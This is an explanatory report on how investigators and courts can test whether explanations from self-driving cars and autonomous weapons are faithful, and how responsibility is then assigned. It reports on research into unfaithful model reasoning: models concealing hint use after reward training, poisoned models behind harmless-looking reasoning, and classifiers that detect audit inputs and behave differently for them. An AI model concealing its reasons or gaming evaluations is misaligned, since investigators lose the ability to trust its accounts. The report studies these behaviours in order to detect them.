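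These figures don't apply directly to the munition in the ambulance case, which used a heat-sensing camera, but they make it more plausible that its network had learned to detect dust. Investigators could test this in the same way, by removing the vehicle from the recorded image patch and checking whether the score stayed near 0.91. If it did, they would learn more than they could from a heatmap.

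Engineers can also build a recogniser whose decisions are easier to inspect. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) describes a method that converts a network's internal features into components corresponding to physical sources of radar reflection, then adds their weighted contributions to produce a prediction. An investigator could see how much each component contributed. This helps only if the developer uses such a design before the weapon goes into service.

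### What a network represents and what it uses

An attribution map shows which parts of an image affected the network's output, but not what information the network extracted from them. To test for that information, engineers record the network's internal activity on many labelled examples, train a small model called a probe to predict the labels from that activity, and measure its accuracy. If a probe could detect "pedestrian" in the taxi network's early layers while the output was "roadside object", the network would have picked up the information and lost it later. But a probe may also find information that the network never uses.

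Engineers can run a but-for test inside the network to check whether a particular piece of internal activity affected its decision. They take a recorded input, change that activity, run the rest of the network and see how the output changes.

| Method | What it takes | What it returns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | One input and one output | A number for each part of the input | What the network recognised there |
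| Probe | Internal activity on many labelled examples | How accurately the activity predicts a concept | Whether the network uses the concept |
| Internal intervention | One input and a change to internal activity | The change in the output | Whether that activity has the meaning people give it |

Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now commonly use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that represents the first one's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a longer list. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most.

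In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) examined the features inside a planning model that they trained on Waymo driving data. Without labels, they found groups of features that matched the car's route (straight, left or right) in 98.3% of scenes. The model receives the route as an input, which makes this result less impressive. The camera image, alone or combined with the other inputs, accounted for about a third of the variation in the features, and the route and the car's recent motion accounted for the rest.

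They then edited images while keeping everything else the same. When they changed a green light to red in one scene, a few features shifted strongly and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. They also directly amplified features that responded to red lights, stop signs or added pedestrians, to see whether the model would plan to brake harder. The effect went in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. These were open-loop tests on a model with one camera. An investigator who found a "red light" feature in such a network would have a lead, but couldn't assume that the feature controlled the brakes.

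In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two planners that score many possible paths. One of them, GTRS, scores each path separately on criteria such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. They replaced individual features with their average values and measured how each score changed. Features that responded to a car ahead affected the traffic-light score as well as the collision score, probably because a close car in front often meant a junction or a red light in the training data.

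That finding suggests a test for a real inquiry. If a car runs a red light on an empty road, investigators could insert a stopped car into the recorded images and see whether the planner now stops. If it does, the planner had come to rely partly on other cars as a cue for obeying traffic lights, and it would be most dangerous when no other cars were around.

In the other planner, called iPad, removing the rear camera's images changed none of the features. Without knowing this, investigators of a rear-side collision might spend weeks examining rear images that the planner had never learned to use.

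Motzkus and Bernhard also warn that heatmaps for single features can mislead. A feature may represent the weather or the car's own speed, which have no location in the image. In GTRS, the network's design tended to produce bright patches in the centre of the image whatever the feature represented. The autoencoders can mislead too, because the small part of the planner's activity that they omit may include something the planner needs. The planner's driving score was 0.42 with an autoencoder that reproduced 98% of the variation in its activity, and 0.55 with another that reproduced 99%.

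### "What if" questions with provable answers

A replay tests one altered scene at a time, so even a thousand replays leave gaps between the scenes investigators tried. Formal methods can cover a range of scenes at once by translating a program into logic and proving what it would do.

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool for use in trials and official inquiries. An investigator picks a moment from the car's log and chooses which facts may vary. The investigator can then ask whether the program would act in a certain way in every scene within that range (a "would" question) or in at least one (a "might" question). The tool proves the answer. If the answer to a "would" question is no, or the answer to a "might" question is yes, it also supplies a scene that shows this.

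The test case was a simulated crash at a junction. A car without right of way saw another car signalling a right turn and drove out, but the other car went straight on. The researchers had trained three versions of the first car: one penalised heavily for crashing, one rewarded only for speed and one rewarded for causing crashes. All three drove out, so nobody could tell them apart from the log alone.

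The investigator's questions could tell the three cars apart. A different turn signal might have kept the careful car waiting, but not the other two. When the other car's position could also vary, the speed-seeking car still always drove out, while the crash-seeking car sometimes waited. The tool answered the questions about the signal in about eight seconds. The questions about position took between two and five minutes because the program could follow more paths.

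The tool examines the whole program as well as the learned part. In a second example, a medical program expected kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches, so it classed a patient as low risk. An expert who studied only the learned decision rule would have found nothing wrong, because the rule was correct.

Judson and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the car's program and log are genuine. They write that a car, unlike a human witness, cannot lie, but the company that owns it could hand over a different program or an altered log. The tool also requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and it doesn't yet handle deep neural networks. In the taxi case, investigators could use it on the code around the network by treating the network's score as a given. They could find out whether any score between 0.50 and 0.60 would have made the taxi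 brake in time, but not why the umbrella lowered the score.

In a related approach, *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes two measures for assessing how far a system's behaviour tended towards a harm. Agency is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of the harm that the system's choices could have produced. The intention quotient shows where its actual behaviour falls within that range. Suppose the best possible driving would hit a pedestrian 10% of the time, the worst 90% and the car's actual driving 30%. Agency is then 0.8, and the intention quotient is (0.3 − 0.1)/0.8, or 0.25. A quotient near 1 across many similar scenes would be hard to explain as bad luck. Despite its name, the quotient describes behaviour, not a state of mind, and its accuracy depends on the model of how the car and pedestrian move.

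### From the network back to its training data

If the fault is in a line of code, investigators can find out who wrote it and when, change it, and run the program again. Uber's engineers could do this with the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions. Investigators have no comparable method for most faults that a network learns from its training data.

Each training image adjusts millions of internal numbers slightly, and later images adjust them again. Removing one image from a million would almost never change how the taxi labelled the woman, so by the but-for test no image caused the error. The same problem arose with the two sensors, but here there are a million contributors. The error may also come from missing data, such as too few images of people at dusk, in which case there is no faulty image to find.

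Investigators can instead test how a group of training images affected the network, but they have to train it again to do so. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the images in random order, so two networks trained on the same data can label the same woman differently. For a fair test, investigators might train ten networks on the original data and ten on the same data with more images of people at dusk. If eight of the first ten mislabelled her and only one of the second ten did, the shortage of dusk images would be a good explanation. Even then, none of the twenty would be the network that was in the taxi, and training a large network twenty times is expensive.

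Xiong and colleagues treat the study of training data's influence as a separate field from the study of single decisions. Some methods in the first field estimate a training image's influence without retraining the system, which can help investigators choose which groups of images to test. According to Motzkus and Bernhard, developers of end-to-end driving systems fix errors by repeatedly changing the data and retraining, "guided mainly by best guesses". A manufacturer can therefore fix a fault without learning what caused it.

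### When nobody can recreate the conditions

Most of these methods need the original input, or a good copy of it. After a car crash, investigators can often return to the same street at the same hour, as the NTSB did in Tempe. After the strike on the ambulance, the vehicle is wreckage, the dust in the air has cleared, and the road may be under enemy control. If the munition didn't transmit its image patch, investigators have no input to edit, map or replay.

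Investigators could stage the scene again with a similar ambulance, but they would have to guess many of the original conditions. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists conditions that can upset radar recognition, including the target's pose, objects that partly hide it, the grainy noise in radar images and electronic jamming. Heat-sensing cameras are affected by other conditions, such as engine temperature, sunlight on metal and smoke. Investigators also couldn't get an enemy to repeat its jamming. The radar experiments showed that a change of scene can alter a network's accuracy, so a staged test might give a different result for reasons unrelated to the strike.

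Investigators can still establish a tendency. Halpern distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about a particular event. Suppose the same network labels ambulances "military truck" in 30% of staged passes with dust and 2% without. That is good evidence that dust causes the error in general. If investigators also know that the road was dusty that day, they can estimate the chance that the munition would not have hit the ambulance on a clear road as (30 − 2)/30, or about 93%. This assumes that dust never prevents the error and that the staged passes resemble the real one.

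If nobody knows whether the road was dusty, investigators can't apply the 93%. They would know of a defect serious enough to ground the weapon, but they couldn't tell the families whether it caused this strike.

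## Testing whether an explanation is true to the system

A heatmap, a sentence in a log or an expert's report can be convincing but false. To test whether an explanation is faithful to the system, an investigator or court expert works out what should happen if it is, then checks whether that happens. Most of these tests require a working copy of the software, and some also require its weights.

### Change what the explanation names

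Suppose the taxi's maker says that the network labelled the woman "roadside object" because of her umbrella. An expert can test this in four steps:

1. Run the original recording 100 times and count how often the wrong label appears.
2. Edit out the umbrella, leave everything else alone, and run it again.
3. Restore the umbrella and edit out something of similar size that the explanation doesn't mention, such as a litter bin.
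4. Compare the counts.

If the wrong label appears 97 times in the original, 8 times without the umbrella and 96 times without the bin, the explanation that the umbrella caused the error has passed a serious test. If both edits correct the label, the editing itself may be responsible. If neither does, the explanation is probably false, unless a second cause was enough to produce the error by itself.

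The test's reliability depends on the quality of the editing. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared three programs for removing objects from driving footage. They chose one that also removes shadows, reflections and glare, because erasing a car can leave behind the red glow of its tail lights.

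### Scramble the weights

A heatmap can look right because it outlines the objects in a picture, whatever the network did with them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they took a trained network and replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. They made a map before the first change and after each one. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it can't be describing what the network learned.

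When the researchers scrambled parts of the network, maps showing how sensitive the score is to each pixel changed, as did maps from a method called GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the test because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative values in its map no longer matched the original, but people could still make out a bird after several stages of scrambling. A simple edge detector, which involves no training, produced similar pictures. This casts some doubt on the driving maps in *TuringPAI*, which came from Integrated Gradients.

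Later researchers repaired some methods and extended the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that another common method still showed the bird after scrambling, while a corrected version removed most of the bird. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results can depend on how the tester randomises the weights, so an expert should report the procedure. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to object detectors, whose task is closer to that of a car's perception module. Researchers still use the weight test on newer designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

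A map that passes the weight test depends on the network's training, but it may still be wrong about a particular decision. The test is therefore better at ruling out a method than at confirming an explanation.

### Predict new decisions

A true explanation should help people predict what the system will do in situations they haven't seen. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase design that would suit an inquiry. People or other models first predict a system's answers without its explanation, then predict again after reading it. If experts correctly predict a car's braking in 70 of 100 new scenes without the explanation and 85 with it, the explanation contains information about how the car behaves. If they get 70 both times, the explanation hasn't improved their predictions, even if it sounds sensible.

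The published results come from language models, not cars. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model evaluated, the model's explanations of its own answers helped a second model predict its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause. One model misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's "max" and "min" parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30, which suggests that the original names caused it.

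Karvonen and colleagues then gave a predictor access to three tools that read a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools helped it predict the effects of such edits more accurately. Their output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. An expert who presents a list of active "features" as an explanation should therefore have to show that the list improves predictions.

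### Repeat with small changes

The expert can also brighten the images slightly, add sensor noise or shift the frame by a few pixels. If the car still brakes at the same moment but the stated reason changes from "pedestrian" to "parked van", neither reason is reliable. The expert learns less from a stable explanation than from an unstable one, because an edge detector, which doesn't use the driving model at all, would also give nearly the same picture each time.

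Small changes to a system's inputs can also show what it relies on. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) proposes slightly altering the speed and past positions that a driving model receives. If the model plans mainly from what its cameras show, its plan should hardly change. If the plan becomes much worse, an explanation that mentions only the road scene leaves out important inputs.

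### Driving models that state their reasons

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and data such as the car's recent motion, write a description or a reason, and then output a path for the next few seconds. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 writes a sentence such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", then outputs a 6.4-second path.

A driving model's written explanation can be unrelated to its decision, even if it looks like the account that crash investigators would want. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) classes natural-language explanations as intrinsic, meaning that they come from inside the model, rather than post-hoc. But in a model called OneVL, a separate component writes the text, and the car's path doesn't depend on it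 at all, according to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026).

The training data are one reason for doubt. Song and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 the details of a scene and the path a human driver then took, and told it to explain that path. Nobody recorded the driver's actual reasons, so a driving model trained on such text learns to write plausible justifications. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes an earlier Alpamayo model, criticises existing explanation data for being vague and for citing events that happened after the decision. Its developers tied each explanation to a specific driving decision and included only factors that motivated it. That should produce better explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's path depends on them.

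### Does the car do what it says?

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations by hand. A third were unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't in the scene or that the images didn't support. Only three of the eight explanations about yielding were reliable. For 26 of the 100 reliable explanations, the planned path didn't match the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign.

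Wagner and colleagues tested ten models on recordings of rare situations such as road closures and accidents. Depending on the model, at least one action stated in the text differed from the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenes. This measure is strict because each text contained four steering and acceleration actions, and all had to match. For Alpamayo 2, all four matched in only 14% of scenes, although 56% of its individual actions matched.

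In eight of the ten models, the stated actions were usually better than the planned ones when the two differed. Investigators who relied on the text alone would therefore overestimate how well those models drive. The other two, both Alpamayo models, planned better paths than they described.

Manalu and colleagues tested only whether a model's path matched the direction it stated. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, which is worse than a coin toss. Another model, AutoVLA, matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one set. The Alpamayo figure may be too low, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended relative to the car. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right. Yu and colleagues found that automatic checks worked better when they measured paths against the lane.

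### Does the stated reason affect the driving?

A car can act as its written explanation describes even if the explanation had no influence on the action, because the same images may have produced both. To test for influence, researchers change the explanation, keep the images the same, and see whether the car acts differently.

Manalu and colleagues rewrote a driving model's stated decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning, in case the model was reacting only to the wording. Changing the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, about a fifth of the effect of blanking its cameras. In another model, ORION, changing the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

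*VLADriveBench*, by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026), also found that ORION's text matched its driving well, but that the meaning of the text didn't control the driving. Shuffling the words of a text that made the car slow down left the effect intact, and repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled it. As a control, the team fed each model's own text back through the same procedure, and the path didn't change.

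The effect was much stronger in Alpamayo 1.5. When researchers inserted text saying that the road was clear, the simulated car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it had always stopped when it used its own text. The same inserted text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. A model that follows its text is easier to explain, but errors in the text can then cause driving errors.

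When Wagner and colleagues hid the reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 1.5 that plans the path, its driving score rose slightly. This seems to contradict the Uber team's finding, but Wagner and colleagues measured how good the path was, while the Uber team measured how much false text could change it. The Uber team also used a simulator whose images differ from Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely more on text. Investigators would need to repeat the text test on the exact model and scene in dispute.

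Questioning a model after a crash is no substitute for testing how it behaves. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, on what was causing a car's behaviour and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no more likely to plan the right path for the changed scene. A car could therefore answer hypothetical questions, as level 4 of IEEE 7001 requires, but not act as it said it would.

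### What general language models leave out

Researchers have studied written reasoning more extensively in general language models. In a common experiment, they ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both since overtaken by newer models. Young ran the experiment on 12 openly available models, including DeepSeek-R1 again, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If a similar gap exists in cars, investigators should ask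 for the full reasoning text and not a summary.

These percentages depend partly on how researchers count. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that checking for particular words can mislead. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the influence of written reasoning varies with task difficulty.

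The hint experiments show that a model can write several paragraphs of relevant reasoning and still omit what changed its answer. However, none of these percentages measures how often a car's explanation is wrong. A model could easily repeat a quiz hint because the hint is already a sentence, but a shadow on a camera image may have no obvious description.

### Tuning an explanation to clear its maker

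A manufacturer can produce misleading explanations without writing a false sentence. Suppose its engineers train a model to explain late braking, using examples that mention glare, dark clothing and sudden movements but never a confidence threshold or a shortage of training images. Even if every example is true, the model's explanations will tend to attribute a crash to the weather or the victim, because its training never included a reason that implicated the company. The engineers could also try several kinds of heatmap and submit the one that favors the company, such as one that highlights an umbrella.

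Training a model to make its text agree with its actions doesn't solve this. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) rewarded a driving model for text that fitted the scene, the action and its own earlier steps. Their measure of faithfulness was 4% higher than with one existing training method and 18% higher than with another. But they acknowledge that a model can write perfectly consistent text and still compute its action without using that text. A company could use similar training to pass a consistency check without making its model's explanations any more faithful.

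Other rewards can make explanations less faithful. Young describes an experiment in which training led language models to exploit hints more often, though they mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. This happened without anyone training the models to hide anything, because the reward depended on the answer and not on an honest account of how they reached it.

An outside attacker could deliberately make a system's explanations misleading. According to Yu and colleagues, researchers have shown that a poisoned language model can respond to a hidden trigger while writing harmless-looking reasoning. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that manipulated heatmaps. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a biased classifier that recognised the artificial inputs used by two popular explanation methods and gave unbiased results for them. Volkswagen's diesel software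 had similarly cheated by recognising emissions tests.

Investigators should obtain the software before they tell the company which scenes they will use, to make it harder for the company to tailor the software to the test. They should also confirm that the version and checksum match those of the software in the crashed car, and test it on real recordings and staged scenes as well as edited images.

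### When the system is a weapon

No published study appears to have tested whether a fielded weapon's explanations are faithful. The radar experiments that removed vehicles from images come closest, but they tested recognition, not explanations.

A weapons tester with access to the system can still do a good deal of testing, even if the results stay secret. If the contractor won't release the network's weights, the tester can watch the contractor's engineers scramble them on site. The other tests only require running the software on chosen inputs.

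To run a prediction test, the tester could fly the munition's camera, without a warhead, over 50 vehicles, including ambulances on dusty and clean roads. Before the flights, one group would use the developer's explanation to write down which vehicles they expect the system to select, and a second group would do the same without it. If the first group predicts no more accurately than the second, the explanation shouldn't count in the weapons review.

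The tester could also have engineers train a copy of the network to treat dust as a sign of a truck, then check whether the explanation method reports dust. A method that misses this planted flaw is unfit for use, but passing the test doesn't rule out missing a flaw nobody planted. The three tools that failed to help Karvonen and colleagues' predictor had done well in earlier tests with planted behaviour.

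### "Yielded late because of glare"

Suppose a self-driving car brakes about a second late at a pedestrian crossing in the evening, stops on the crossing and knocks a man over. Its log contains the entry "yielded late because of glare", and the manufacturer attributes the collision to sun glare.

An investigator can begin with simple facts. The time and the car's heading show whether the sun was ahead of it, and the images show whether glare covered the man. The log's timestamps show whether the system wrote the sentence before or after it braked. If the sun was behind the car and the images are clear, the explanation has already failed. Otherwise the investigator can run these tests:

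| Test | Supports the log | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the glare from the recorded images | The software orders braking about a second earlier | Braking doesn't change |
| Edit a similar area without glare | Braking doesn't change | Braking comes earlier here too |
| Add glare to recordings in which the car yielded on time | Braking comes later, especially with strong glare | Braking doesn't change |
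| Predict 40 other approaches from the presence of glare | The car is late mainly in glare | It is late about equally often without glare |
| Change the brightness slightly | Braking and the stated reason stay the same | Braking stays the same but the reason changes |
| If a separate model writes the log, scramble the driving network | The log stops blaming glare | The log still blames glare |

Suppose the car brakes 0.9 seconds earlier without the glare, and the control edit has no effect. Suppose it also braked late in 15 of 20 other approaches with glare, but in only 2 of 20 without it. These results would be strong evidence that glare delayed the braking. But if the log still gives glare as the cause after the investigator scrambles the driving network, the model that writes the log is basing its explanation on the image rather than the network's decision. The explanation was correct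 in this case, but the investigator would need to check each of the model's other entries.

Replacing the word "glare" in the log would test only whether the text influenced the braking, and the sentence can be true even if it didn't.

The investigator should also run the previous version of the software on the same images. Suppose the old version brakes on time because it acts on radar, which glare doesn't affect, while the new version waits for the cameras to confirm what the radar detects. The log is then accurate but leaves out the cause that the manufacturer controlled, which is the change to the software.

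## Assigning responsibility on the strength of an explanation

Suppose investigators have confirmed that the taxi mislabelled the woman because an engineer had raised the threshold for reporting a pedestrian from 0.50 to 0.60. This explains the machine's decision, but it doesn't settle who should pay compensation or face a charge. To decide that, a court also has to examine what people did and knew, and the questions it must answer about them are different under the law of war than under road law.

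### Negligence and defective products

According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), to win a negligence claim in the United States, a victim generally has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, factual causation, a sufficient legal connection between the breach and the injury, and damage. The but-for test deals with factual causation. The legal connection depends largely on whether a careful person would have foreseen that kind of harm.

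A replay with the old threshold could prove causation in the taxi case, but not breach. To prove breach, the woman's lawyers need to find out what the company knew when the engineer made the change. If its own tests showed that pedestrians at dusk often scored between 0.50 and 0.60, it could have foreseen the collision and avoided it by keeping the old setting. If thorough tests at dusk had found no such pedestrians, the company would have a reasonable defence, even though the change caused her injury.

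Some judges use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose the new threshold causes one extra serious injury a year across the fleet, at a cost of $2 million, while the old one would cause $500,000 worth of minor collisions and lost business through needless braking. Because $500,000 is less than $2 million, keeping the old threshold was the careful choice. An explanation helps experts estimate P, because once they know which situations trigger the error, they can count those situations in the fleet's records.

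In product liability claims, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The old threshold is an obvious candidate for that design, and the company would have to argue that this threshold made the taxi more dangerous in other ways. Other courts ask what safety a consumer would expect, and courts applying EU law ask what safety a person is entitled to expect. The woman needs much less explanation to meet either of these tests, because people can reasonably expect a driverless taxi to brake for someone it detected 30 metres ahead, whatever label it gave her.

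Buiten and colleagues suggest that courts could also count poor explainability towards finding a product defective, if the maker could reasonably have chosen a more explainable design. This would give makers a reason to build explainable systems. But a car with an opaque system might hit fewer people, and a court applying law meant to prevent injuries would have little reason to prefer a more dangerous car because its decisions are easier to explain.

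The law can also compensate victims without settling any of this. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer generally pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim the money from whoever was at fault. The victim may therefore need little more than the control log to make a claim.

### Criminal charges after the Tempe crash

A prosecutor has to prove a person's state of mind as well as the cause of death. Under the Model Penal Code, which has influenced many American states' laws, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial risk, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have noticed. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Marta Bo uses these categories to compare the programmers of self-driving cars with those of autonomous weapons, starting with the Uber crash in Tempe.

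Prosecutors announced in March 2019 they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The NTSB published its account of the discarded tracking history and the suppressed braking eight months later. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much of the responsibility was hers.

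The case against Vasquez needed little explanation of the software, since the streaming records and footage from the camera facing her were evidence of inattention. Her lawyers would have had more use for such an explanation. Bo points out that people who only supervise automation become complacent and may be unable to retake control, and that a badly designed interface could relieve a driver of criminal responsibility. Uber's system gave no alert when it began suppressing the brakes.

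To prosecute a company, the state often needs to explain how the company was managed more than how its software worked. In the UK, corporate manslaughter requires a gross breach of duty, and the way senior managers ran the company's activities must be a substantial part of that breach. Under that test, Uber's decisions to put one operator in each car and rarely check the recordings would probably matter more than how the system labelled the pedestrian.

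### When a civilian death may be lawful

A road death is presumed to be a failure. No traffic rule lets a taxi hit a pedestrian in return for some benefit, so an inquiry starts by asking what went wrong, even if it ends by blaming nobody. In war, an attack that kills civilians can be lawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack only if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) observes that this comparison leaves attackers broad discretion. An attacker who hits a protected target by mistake may also have acted lawfully, if the mistake was reasonable and the attacker took feasible precautions.

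The words "expected" and "anticipated" refer to the time before the attack. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. A military explanation therefore has to establish what people knew and expected, as well as what the machine did.

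An investigator who studied only the munition could not tell whether the ambulance strike was lawful. The strike may have been a lawful mistake if realistic trials had found that the munition almost never confused ambulances with trucks, and recent surveillance had shown only military traffic on the road. It was probably unlawful if the unit had read a trial report showing that the munition mislabelled 30% of ambulances in dusty conditions, and then launched it over a dusty road that ambulances used. The logs would be identical in both cases, with the munition giving the ambulance a score of 0.91 and then diving.

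Hindsight can mislead people when they assign responsibility. If engineers discover a month later that dust caused the error, that doesn't prove the unit should have known about it.

An explanation that an officer reads before approving an attack can also affect whether the attack was lawful. Suppose a decision-support system labels an ambulance "military truck" and highlights what looks like a canvas cover. If the highlighting convinces the officer to approve the attack, the mistake may be reasonable even if the highlighting has nothing to do with how the network reached its label. The false explanation would then have contributed to the deaths and helped to excuse the officer. An inquiry would have to turn to the people who built and approved the display.

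### Attackers, commanders and states

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against medical transport that displays the red cross. A crew that honestly believed it was attacking trucks lacked that intention. A crew that knew of the 30% error rate and launched anyway is a harder case. Bo notes that the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for indiscriminate attacks, but that lawyers still dispute whether recklessness is enough under the Rome Statute.

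Carelessness alone is not a war crime. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. Its commander for the region said that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. National military law may still punish carelessness as dereliction of duty.

Commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. Under the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must show that the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits autonomous weapons poorly, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and a munition can't commit one. If the launch crew made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. A prosecutor could still charge the commander directly with ordering an attack knowing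 it would be indiscriminate. The evidence would be the dated test reports and warnings that reached the commander. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, describes the Israeli military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, which identifies whom to question but doesn't establish what that person knew.

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breached one of its obligations. Soldiers' conduct counts as the state's, so attribution is easy once investigators know whose munition it was. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake prevents a breach. If it does, the families need the same evidence of what people knew that a prosecutor would need; otherwise, they may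 need to prove little more than that the state attacked an ambulance.

| Legal test | What an explanation of the machine can show | What other evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Which choice caused the error, and how often it recurs | What the company knew or should have known |
| Product defect | Whether another design would have prevented the harm | The drawbacks of that design, or the safety people may expect |
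| Negligent homicide | Whether an attentive driver or a different setting would have prevented the death | How far the accused fell short of reasonable care |
| War crime | Whether the weapon behaved as the attackers expected | Their intent and knowledge |
| Command responsibility | Which warning signs existed | A subordinate's crime, and what the commander knew and did |
| State responsibility | Whose weapon hit the target, and why | Possibly, whether the mistake was reasonable |

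### Programmers of cars and of weapons

Bo argues that the law focuses too much on users and too little on programmers, who make crucial decisions about how cars and weapons behave. Both kinds of machine depend on software that recognises objects, and a death may occur long after the program was written. A but-for test would count too many people as causes, since a crash might not have happened without the engineer, the data labellers or the driver. Bo would therefore hold programmers responsible only for risks that they could understand and foresee, and that their job required them to prevent.

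Ordinary criminal law and the law of war crimes differ most in how they treat carelessness. Suppose one engineer raises the taxi's threshold for reporting pedestrians, another lowers the munition's threshold for attacking trucks, and neither notices a danger that a competent engineer would have noticed. The taxi engineer could be charged with negligent homicide if a pedestrian dies, but the weapon engineer has not committed a war crime. An explanation of the car's error could therefore support a prosecution even if it shows only that the engineer should have noticed the danger, whereas a war-crimes prosecutor would need evidence that the weapon engineer actually saw it.

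Weapon programmers, however, may be closer to the harm. Bo suggests that they might have to update a system or change its target settings before or during an operation, and could then foresee risks in a particular attack. They also face enemies who jam signals and disguise targets. A programmer's responsibility for an error that an enemy caused would depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the interference and protected the weapon against it.

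Bo assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about how reliable training data is to owe duties of care over it, and would not blame them for labelers' mistakes. That assumption looks increasingly generous to programmers, because published experiments have shown recognition software identifying vehicles from the background alone. An engineer who never tests for this is therefore ignoring a known risk.

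### The responsibility gap and the nearest human

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible only for what they can control and foresee. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could control or foresee, so it would be unfair to blame either of them.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unethical to use autonomous weapons. He held that a war can be just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and he thought nobody could for the deaths these weapons cause. The programmer may have warned that the weapon was unpredictable, the commander can't control which targets it chooses, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

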